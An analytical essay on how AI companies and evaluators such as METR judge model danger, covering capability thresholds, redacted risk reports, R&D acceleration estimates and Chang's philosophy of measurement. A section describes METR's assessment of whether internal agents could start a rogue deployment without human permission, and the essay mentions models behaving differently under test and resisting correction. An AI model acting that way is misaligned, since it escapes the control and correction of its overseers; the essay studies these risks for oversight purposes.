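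The survey was less decisive than it first appears. Anthropic's policy required any model past the threshold to have a certain standard of security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard. Anthropic had also promised to write such a case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so that compliance would not depend on what it called difficult and subjective assessments.

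The resulting document, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, still depends heavily on judgement. It concludes that the risk of the model autonomously contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". One of its premises is that Anthropic's training tasks are too narrow to encourage power-seeking. Anthropic admits that it has no satisfactory definition of narrowness and that the claim comes from its researchers' intuition. To quantify this intuition, it had Claude Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage such behaviour. Apart from a few environments where the grading failed to run, none scored above 18. The scoring is a useful check for tasks that the researchers might have overlooked, but it relies on another model whose judgement nobody has calibrated on this question.

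METR also agreed with that document's conclusion, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In both reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's verdict partly because of evidence that came after the decision.

### From yes-or-no thresholds to overall risk

In the same month as the release, Anthropic shifted its policy away from asking whether a model had crossed a threshold and towards assessing the overall level of risk. The new Risk Reports cover what models can do, how they tend to behave and what safeguards are in place, and then give a conclusion about each kind of danger. They also separate the risk Anthropic adds from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

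There is a good case for this change, because a threshold defined by ability alone leaves out a model's safeguards and surroundings. An overall assessment can include these, along with the model's record in use, which METR found the most persuasive evidence. The drawback is that assessors have more freedom. People can at least argue about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, but they have no agreed number for "very low".

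Anthropic still used thresholds. Its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" was now a doubling of the pace of progress, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. That threshold became awkward in the August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly but not yet by a factor of two.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of that report. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within a few hundredths, so "less than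 two" was accurate about the central estimate but misled readers about how close the company was to its threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said the public report understated the acceleration overall, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

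### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR examined the acceleration directly between 12 August and 29 October, using Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR described this conclusion as subjective and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

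The main public evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had risen on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that an earlier estimate of 1.7, from the Haiku 5.5 system card, was lower because it did not include the newest unreleased models. Anyone limited to public models would therefore have seen a smaller change.

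The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure, and someone had to decide how much weight each deserved. Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is not real, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

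METR considered Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity very weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. This was double what they had reported a few months before with an earlier model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR discounted the polls because people had put little effort into their answers, and because faster individuals do not make a company faster to the same degree.

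Some simple arithmetic shows how large that second effect can be. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f = 0.5 and s = 12, the answer is about 1.85. If half the work became twelve times faster but the other half consisted of, say, waiting for training runs to finish, the overall pace would less than double. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the staff could have been accurate about their own tasks and still been a very poor guide to the company's progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had similar doubts about an earlier claim that Claude Mythos made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood's low-confidence guess at the comparable speed-up in labour was about 1.55.

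METR also estimated how much of the current acceleration came from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80%. That figure is an expert judgement made after seeing a great deal of data, not a measurement, and METR described it as substantially uncertain.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. This makes the redactions more serious, because outsiders might have interpreted the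 same evidence differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and show other developers how to go faster. The second argument has some merit, since publishing the evidence could worsen the very risk that METR was assessing. But it isn't a reason for the public to settle for one outside reader, because a government body or a second group of evaluators could examine the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that the US Congress should see it and endorsed a proposal to subpoena the company.

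Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer had made the final decision on Opus 4.6. By this time McCandlish was also the responsible scaling officer, so co-founders held both posts. They may be careful judges, and they have evidence that nobody outside has, but they also have a large interest in the outcome.

### The threshold decision of 10 November

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The figures alone could not show whether she was right, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above two, and progress on well-specified tasks may differ from overall progress.

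Anthropic gave its own answer on 10 November, five days after METR published, when it amended its registration statement for a stock-market listing (covered in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The company stated that it had met the threshold, and based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because an expected speed-up is enough to meet the threshold.

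In February, Anthropic used its employees' forecasts about the next three months to conclude that a model fell short of a threshold. In November, it used expectations about future models to conclude that it had met one. The November judgement is no easier to verify, but if those expectations prove too high, Anthropic will have taken on safety obligations somewhat early. An error in February could have left a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards.

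Because Anthropic relied on expectations, it also did not have to establish whether the current figure was 1.9 or 2.1. That seems sensible when a measurement is so imprecise and the quantity is rising. However, the statement appeared in a document for investors, who may find rapid progress attractive, so safety may not have been the company's only motive for making it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

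At OpenAI, too, company leaders make the final decision on whether to release a model. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the evidence and recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The evidence comes from automated tests that staff can run often, supplemented by slower work such as adversarial testing by people and consultation with experts.

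Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broadly similar. Tests are supposed to give warning before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches one, the 2025 version of the framework calls for a safety case, which an internal governance body has to find adequate before general release. At all three companies, employees interpret the evidence and senior figures decide whether the interpretation is good enough.

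The companies report inconclusive results differently. In February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold but admitted that the margin was unclear. Google said only that it could not rule out several hazardous levels for Gemini 4 Argon. Given much the same evidence, one company could report that a model is probably below a threshold, while another could report that it cannot rule out that the model has reached it. Comparing the verdicts would therefore be misleading without also comparing the standards of proof behind them.

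Outside checks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are voluntary and vary from case to case. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). AVERI, an auditing organisation, carried out an audit at Google DeepMind in 2026. AVERI's leader, Miles Brundage, said it took no compensation for the work, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. METR similarly accepts access and free usage from the companies but no payment.

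Evaluators who refuse payment from the companies they examine avoid an obvious conflict of interest, but they still depend on those companies for access. Refusing payment also limits how much auditing anyone can do. Brundage has raised the idea of pooling industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale, which might also make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

### A judgement across four companies

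Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed the companies' internal use of AI agents rather than the release of any one model. This matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it to the public.

METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and public sources, and organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a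 small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

There is no formula for drawing that conclusion from the evidence. But dividing the question into three parts makes disagreement easier to locate, because a critic can accept METR's view of what the agents could do and still dispute whether they would try. Looking at four companies together also made METR less dependent on what any one developer said about itself.

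The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on several earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

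Participants could also withdraw without public notice at any point before they approved the use of their private information. METR offered this option to secure cooperation, and without it there might have been no report. But the option means readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot, disliked what METR was finding and left.

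## Can a weakly justified judgement be a sound starting point for inquiry?

Nobody can directly check METR's conclusion about rogue deployments, because that would require a reliable measure of how dangerous the companies' AI agents were. To know that a measure is reliable, researchers would have to test it on models when they already know how dangerous those models are, and finding that out also requires a reliable measure.

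The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means concerning a law). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on his 2004 book of that name, sets it out in steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X that they cannot observe directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y. For this they need a law that connects the two:

X = f(Y)

Suppose researchers want to measure a quantity X that they can't observe directly, using a quantity Y that they can observe and a function f that relates the two. For a thermometer, X is the temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. For an AI model, X is its dangerousness, and Y might be a score on a test of laboratory planning or the number of experts who think the model is safe. To discover the form of f, researchers would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but they have no values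 of X.

Test designers often don't address this problem. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review in which more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that few safety benchmarks try to link their scores to an outside standard. One exception is MEDFAIR, which ties its fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance. Nobody can do the same for a danger score, because there are no established measures of catastrophe.

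### Foundations or corrections

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from others, and that all our other justified beliefs rest on these. On this view, the study of AI danger should begin only from secure claims. Nobody doubts, for example, that a particular model wrote a program that ran, or that software that only plays chess cannot help anyone make a virus. But such claims are very little help in predicting what a frontier model would do in untried circumstances, and reaching a verdict from them requires the same disputed assumptions about elicitation and real users that make test scores hard to interpret.

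Even a strict foundationalist would presumably rely on a weakly justified judgement when deciding which software to hold back. She might conclude that companies should release nothing until they have secure claims about danger, but presumably she would still let them release a spelling checker. Her reason for treating a frontier model differently would be that it is more likely to be dangerous.

Coherentists deny that any belief justifies itself. They hold that a belief is justified by its place in a system whose parts support one another. A familiar objection is that the parts of a well-constructed conspiracy theory also support one another. Chang responds that coherentism works better as an account of progress than of justification. People begin by affirming the knowledge they have, perhaps while suspecting that it is flawed, and use it to make discoveries that change it. In this process,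 which he calls epistemic iteration, people create successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to better serve certain goals of inquiry.

The NYU notes illustrate the idea with Newton's method for solving equations, in which one guesses an answer and repeatedly improves it:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ)

A poor starting guess can be harmless, as Newton's method for finding the square root of 2 shows. Applied to f(x) = x² − 2, the method turns a guess of 1 into 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, and a much worse guess of 3 reaches 1.4142 just one step later. But a guess of 0 fails because the next step requires dividing by zero, and a guess of −1 settles on −1.4142, which is just as stable but cannot be the length of a square's diagonal. The method works because anyone can square a guess and see how far the result is from 2. Judgements of AI danger can improve in the same way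 only if something comparable can show people their mistakes.

### How temperature became measurable

Chang's main example is temperature, which people first judged by bodily sensation. They could tell that fire was hotter than snow, and they had no other standard, though they had reasons to distrust this one. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

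Around 1600, investigators began to use thermoscopes, in which a fluid expands as it gets hotter. Without a meaningful numerical scale, a thermoscope shows only which of two things is hotter. People had reason to trust it because it broadly agreed with touch, but once they trusted it, they could use it to overrule touch. For example, lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold water, but the thermoscope gives a single reading. It also shows that caves are warmer in summer than in winter, although they feel cooler in summer (Isaac 2019, *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*).

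Chang's principle of respect describes this relation between old and new standards. People who introduce a new standard should keep it in agreement with the old one as far as is plausible, but the old one does not have unconditional authority. The new standard does not follow logically from the old and may contradict it. Chang asks for "sufficient" agreement but gives no figure, so people could abuse the principle by calling any unwelcome disagreement a correction. Being able to explain the old standard's mistake helps guard against this. A thermoscope that ranked snow as hotter than fire would have been broken, but one that disagreed with a chilled hand about a basin of water was an improvement, and people could see why the hand was wrong.

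To put numbers on a scale, instrument makers needed fixed points, which are phenomena that always occur at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards. The NYU notes list proposals such as the first frost at night, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a hand held still could endure. A thermoscope was good enough to test such proposals because it can show that two frosts differ in temperature, though not by how many degrees.

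Boiling water was a better candidate for a fixed point, but the temperature at which it boiled varied considerably. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that when the Royal Society appointed a committee on the subject in 1776, even the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of the difference. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove dissolved air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before boiling explosively. In 1812 Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one.

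Henry Cavendish proposed using the temperature of the steam, rather than of the boiling water, as the fixed point. This worked well. In a later experiment, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree over 100°C even when the water was above 105°C. Then in the 1880s John Aitken found that, without dust, steam can cool below its supposed fixed point without condensing. The standard had worked partly by luck, because air on earth is nearly always dusty and nobody had thought to filter it. Granados Mateo quotes Chang's conclusion that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured."

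With two fixed points, a maker could mark 0 and 100 on a tube and divide the space between them equally. Thermometers with different liquids then agreed at 0 and 100 but differed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26. De Luc tried to settle which was right by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature of the mixture. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees on his scale, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he favoured mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this.

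In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. If they did not, that type could not be accurate. At about 350°C, mercury thermometers made from two kinds of glass differed by 6.5 degrees, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This test needed almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing has one temperature at a time. Regnault even used mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to correct for the air in his apparatus's thin connecting tubes. This was reasonable because the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered.

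Regnault's test could have failed to single out one type of thermometer. Two types might each have passed and still disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed. The test also didn't prove that the air thermometer was right, since there was always something else to vary. As Granados Mateo points out, Regnault had to use trained judgement to decide when the agreement was good enough to build on.

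William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature without reference to any particular substance. His definition of 1854 uses an ideal heat engine, which has no friction or other losses. The engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at a lower temperature T₂, and the temperatures stand in the same ratio as the heats:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Nobody can build such an engine, so to connect the definition with real thermometers, Thomson and James Joule measured how gases cool when they pass through a narrow opening. From this they worked out how far an air thermometer departs from the absolute scale, which at 300°C was about 0.4 degrees. The calculation was circular because the formula for the correction contained the absolute temperature they were trying to find. The NYU notes credit Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier with an 1887 procedure that uses the air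 thermometer's reading in place of the absolute temperature, calculates the correction, adjusts the thermometer and repeats. Physicists thus used the air thermometer, the best instrument of Regnault's day, to help find its own errors.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress. In enrichment, people add to what they already accept without rejecting any of it, as when they went from ranking temperatures to assigning them numbers. In self-correction, they use what they already accept to discover that part of it is wrong, much as someone might need to wear their glasses to see that the lenses are scratched.

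### Falsehoods that are true enough

Substituting an air-thermometer reading for an absolute temperature is strictly a mistake, but a small one. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that an account can contain falsehoods and still provide understanding, and she calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". A standard example is the ideal gas, whose molecules have no size and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, but imagining one helps us see how pressure, volume and temperature are related. The model is accurate enough for the air in a bicycle tyre, though not for steam that is about to condense. Elgin still requires the account as a whole to rest on fact, respond to evidence and support further inferences.

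*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns this view into a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. Those who prepare the safety case must show that its argument is coherent and supported by evidence, and that its simplifications are true enough for the decision. They must also show that the argument agrees with outside sources or explain why it does not.

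Whether a simplification is true enough depends on what it is used for. For example, evaluators might assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. This is false of some current models, but the assumption probably does little harm in a test of French translation. In a test for deception, the same assumption could make the result worthless.

The decision-maker also has to record what they do not understand. For each gap, they state how well they understand the matter and whether the decision depends on it. An executive need not know how a test works internally if only the result matters to her. If she cannot follow an assumption the decision depends on, she has to close the gap, explain why she can trust someone else's understanding, or decline to decide. Anthropic would have benefited from doing this for its intuition that its training tasks were too narrow to encourage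 power-seeking.

Barrett and colleagues tried the procedure on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They also applied it to a much more uncertain case, the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that the procedure prompted changes to the decision, the system and the safety argument. This is rather weak evidence that it improves decisions, because they were testing their own procedure. They have not yet checked whether their proposed tests can detect when a decision-maker lacks understanding.

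### From a ranking of models to a measure

The study of AI danger seems to be somewhere between touch and the thermoscope, and its equivalent of touch is an expert's ranking. Suppose a panel ranks ten models, from GPT-2 (2019) to the frontier models of 2026, by how much each would help a novice in a biology laboratory if its safeguards were off. The panel should consider one kind of harm in one setting at a time, because a model that is hazardous in biology may be harmless in hacking. The experts might well disagree about models close together on the list, but hardly any would put GPT-2 near the top.

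Researchers can then compare candidate tests with the ranking. A test that only counted refusals might rank GPT-2 as the most dangerous of the ten, because its developers never trained it to refuse anything. Researchers should drop that test as a measure of this danger and keep those that mostly agree with the ranking. They can then use the remaining tests to correct the ranking where the experts were least sure. If a trial with real participants and a test of troubleshooting both put the sixth model above the fourth, the experts should reconsider their ranking and look for the source of their mistake. Perhaps they had only used the sixth model without the right tools.

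Test results and expert judgement have already been used to correct each other. The novice laboratory trial changed several experts' estimates of risk, and expert advice changed the warning threshold on Anthropic's virus-protocol test. Expert judgements can also be checked in the way instruments are. Chang and Barwich (2015) argue in *Sensory Measurements* that sensory judgements, such as those in smell tests, deserve to count as measurements and face the same problems of standardisation as physical ones. One could, for instance, give a panel of experts the same model twice under different names and see whether the panel's verdict changed.

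Regnault's test also has a counterpart here, since evaluators can hold a model fixed and vary things that should not affect the results, such as the wording of the questions or the team that runs the test. The shifts that Jo and Wilson found when they reworded questions suggest that some common benchmarks would do badly on this test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. Convergent validity requires tests of the same property to agree, and discriminant validity requires that scores on tests of different properties not track each other closely. Discriminant validity is easy to neglect. If scores on a danger test rise and fall exactly with scores on general knowledge, the test may be measuring general ability rather than danger.

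Attaching numbers to a ranking does not make its steps equal. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's models is a true speed-up only if ten points near the top of the benchmark index represent as large an improvement as ten points lower down. Makers of mercury and alcohol thermometers similarly assumed that equal spaces between their marks represented equal differences in temperature, and they could not both have been right. Nobody can yet say that one model is twice as dangerous as another.

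Chang judges progress by gains in recognised virtues of a theory, such as consistency, precision and scope. He argues that truth cannot serve as the working criterion, because nobody can compare a temperature scale with temperature itself. In the study of AI danger, progress might mean that separate teams reach closer results on the same model, or that researchers can explain why an earlier judgement went wrong. Successful prediction of something that played no part in building the tests, such as the outcome of the next laboratory trial, probably deserves the most weight, because people want a measure of danger in order to anticipate harm. More benchmarks would not in themselves be progress, nor would closer agreement among experts who had merely spent more time talking to each other.

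Better measures can also leave out useful information. *AI ethics in computational psychiatry* warns that psychiatrists who replace subjective measures with objective ones may come to neglect parts of their patients' conscious experience. Similarly, if Anthropic had replaced its staff survey on Opus 4.6 with a score, it might have lost the staff's comments on the model's weaknesses.

### When agreement reflects a shared mistake

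Several measures may agree only because they share an error. In the eighteenth century, kilns were hot enough to destroy an ordinary thermometer, so the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured their heat by how much standard pieces of clay shrank in them. His critics used other methods, which gave much lower temperatures. They were right that his figures were too high, but according to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each of these methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

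Experts on AI danger have particular reason to worry about this, since many of them have worked for the same few companies, read the same papers and formed their views on the same handful of models. Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ² and that any two experts' errors have correlation ρ. The average of n experts' judgements then has an error variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the correlation between experts' errors (ρ) is 0.5, the average of 16 experts is slightly less reliable than the average of two independent ones, and adding more experts would never make it more reliable than that. The value 0.5 is only illustrative, but the example shows why a near-unanimous panel can be much less informative than it looks.

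Barrett and colleagues describe a related failure they call pathological coherence, in which a safety case is coherent only because its writers excluded awkward facts, smoothed over dissent or narrowed the boundary of the system. They suggest that reviewers look for these faults directly, and treat a decision-maker's unease as a reason to start looking.

Psychiatry shows how long people can keep a doubtful starting point. According to *A Network View on Psychiatric Disorders*, field studies had produced evidence against sharply separate diagnostic categories decades before 1980, when the third edition of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual appeared. The categories survived for decades more, partly because people thought clinicians could hardly make decisions without clear boundaries. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes increasing dissatisfaction with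 the validity of the criteria through the manual's later revisions, so repeated revision evidently does not guarantee correction. AI companies also have to make yes-or-no decisions, which makes capability thresholds attractive and could keep them in use even if the evidence turned against them.

Tests can entrench a starting point as well. Kalaitzidis gives the example of a proposal for AI that learns autonomously. Its design departs from the dominant approach, but the evaluation that defines success reintroduces that approach's assumptions.

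Isaac's work suggests, as a partial answer, that agreement between methods counts for more when they depend on different assumptions. Early in the twentieth century, Jean Perrin estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random jittering of tiny grains in a fluid. Robert Millikan derived it from measurements of the electric charge on oil drops, where the same jittering was only a source of noise. A mistake in the theory of jittering could not easily explain why their values were similar. Both methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so on Isaac's account their agreement supports the value of the constant but does not give the same support to that assumption.

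Trials with human novices, automated tests, records of real incidents and studies of models' internal workings have fairly different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be much better evidence than agreement between four sets of exam questions. But if a model recognises that it is being tested, even behavioural tests with very different designs could all be falsely reassuring in the same way. A crude method that does not rely on behaviour under test may therefore add more evidence than another precise behavioural test.

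### A changing subject and costly errors

Thermometry had a stable subject, since pure water boils under given conditions just as it did in De Luc's time. Developers replace AI models within months, so by the time researchers have worked out a good measure for one generation, it may be of little use for current models. Unlike the mercury in a thermometer, models are also trained to do well on tests, which can make their results misleading.

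AI researchers do have one advantage, because a developer can store the numbers that make up a model and run it with the same settings ten years later. This gives a more stable reference than a kettle. But dangerousness also depends on people and surroundings, which are harder to preserve. A novice in a 2030 trial will probably have used AI for years, so the comparison group will differ from those in earlier trials.

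More abstract concepts could help a measure outlast particular models. An experiment in which a model resists correction shows only what that model did under those conditions. Kelvin's definition of temperature did not refer to any particular substance, so it applied even to substances nobody had tested. An account of why AI systems in general resist correction might likewise apply to new designs. But Kelvin's definition was of little practical use until he and Joule connected it to gas thermometers, and an abstract theory of AI that nobody can connect to a measurement is hard to correct. It seems best to develop theory and measurement together, in small steps. If the most dangerous systems arrive soon, they are more likely to resemble current ones, so today's concrete results would be more relevant, but researchers would have less time to improve them. Any scale may also fail outside the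 range in which people tested it.

The difference in how much harm mistakes can do is harder to answer. De Luc's experiments took him some weeks of shaking a flask, and an instrument maker with a poor fixed point sold poor thermometers. A wrong judgement about an AI model could contribute to mass death, and people cannot plan to learn from that kind of error by making it. Scientists also had more than two centuries to get from the thermoscope to a well-corrected absolute scale.

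This objection limits how people should correct their judgements, but it gives them no better starting point. They can look for errors where mistakes do little harm, for example by predicting the results of harmless experiments, studying near misses and beginning with releases that a company can reverse. A judgement too weak to justify a release can still be good enough to guide research.

Even so, learning from minor errors will be uneven. If a company withholds a model because it seems dangerous, there may never be much evidence about whether the company was right. If it releases a model that seems safe, it will learn about common problems fairly quickly but may learn nothing about rare catastrophic ones. If each of 20 releases carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, there would still be about an 82% chance that none occurred (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), so an uneventful record would be only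 weak evidence that the experts who approved the releases had judged them well.

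## Who is an expert on AI danger, and how accurate have experts been?

Experts' judgement is best assessed by looking at how they acquired their skills and how well they did on questions that now have answers. A run of AI releases without incident is weak evidence that the people who approved them have good judgement. Since 2022, researchers have compared experts' predictions with the exam scores of new AI models, the progress of beginners in a laboratory and the speed of programmers at work.

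### When to trust an intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, who usually thought of only one plan, imagined carrying it out and went ahead if it seemed to work. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman instead studied confident people who were wrong, and had been one himself. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could foresee how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt that he understood each candidate.

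Kahneman and Klein compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They proposed two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for the cues an expert notices to predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, for example, but the odds are stable and good play reliably improves a player's chances. An expert's own confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

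Four groups regularly give opinions on AI danger, and each meets these conditions for some questions:

- Machine-learning researchers learn within hours or weeks whether a training run has worked, so they should have good intuitions about training models. They get almost no practice at predicting what strangers will do with the result.
- Safety evaluators practise on a more relevant task, but their feedback is lopsided. If they miss an ability, another team may find it and embarrass them. If they correctly conclude that a model lacks an ability, nobody can confirm it.
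- Specialists such as virologists work in a fairly regular environment, where cells live or die. But they have mostly watched trained people in well-run laboratories, and few have seen dozens of beginners work alone with a chatbot.
- Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, get clear feedback on a great many questions and learn what a 10% chance feels like. Most of those questions are about events a few months or years away, and hardly any are about unprecedented ones.

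None of the four has had repeated practice, with feedback, at judging whether a new model will lead to severe harm. They may have excellent intuitions about related questions, which makes it easy to overrate their intuitions about this one. Explicit reasoning can partly make up for this, since other people can check it, but judgements of AI danger usually depend on intuition as well.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

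A minister who hears two experts contradict each other knows too little about AI to judge their claims directly. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/expert problem. He defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it. Being slightly less misinformed than the public is not enough, and neither is a reputation for expertise alone.

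Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use. All five are harder to use for AI danger than for, say, astronomy:

- The experts' arguments. A novice may be unable to verify the premises but can notice which expert answers objections and which ignores them. This helps less when a company keeps the relevant evidence secret.
- The agreement of other experts, which adds little if they all took their view from the same source.
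- The appraisals of people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and prizes. There is no recognised qualification in AI danger, and the prizes in computer science mostly reward people for making things work.
- The experts' interests and biases.
- Their track records. A novice who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day.

The three researchers who did most to establish modern neural networks disagree about the dangers of AI, so their credentials do little to settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that AI could endanger humanity, while Yann LeCun is unconvinced. The essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* credits all three with backing neural networks when most of their field preferred hand-written symbolic rules. But it suggests that they were right partly for the wrong reason, the networks' resemblance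 to the brain, and adds that they did not foresee how fast AI would advance in the years before their warnings. A good record at choosing a research programme is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but rather weak evidence of good judgement about its dangers.

Experts may have a financial interest in either overstating or understating the danger. Company employees may own shares that would lose value if the public came to think the products were dangerous. Safety researchers may depend on funding that they would lose if the public came to think the products were harmless. Because it is so easy to find a motive on either side, an expert's interests seem more useful for deciding how carefully to check a claim than for judging whether it is true.

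### What company staff know and what may bias them

Staff at AI companies use models that the public has not seen, know how their colleagues trained them, and can read records of failures and near misses. They also know how hard the testers tried. This knowledge gives them a large advantage over outsiders, who often have to make assumptions instead.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that a line of the new code was as good and as concise as a line of the old, and every standard economic model he tried then implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with both the assumptions and the conclusion. Someone at Anthropic could at least read the new code to see whether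 it was padded.

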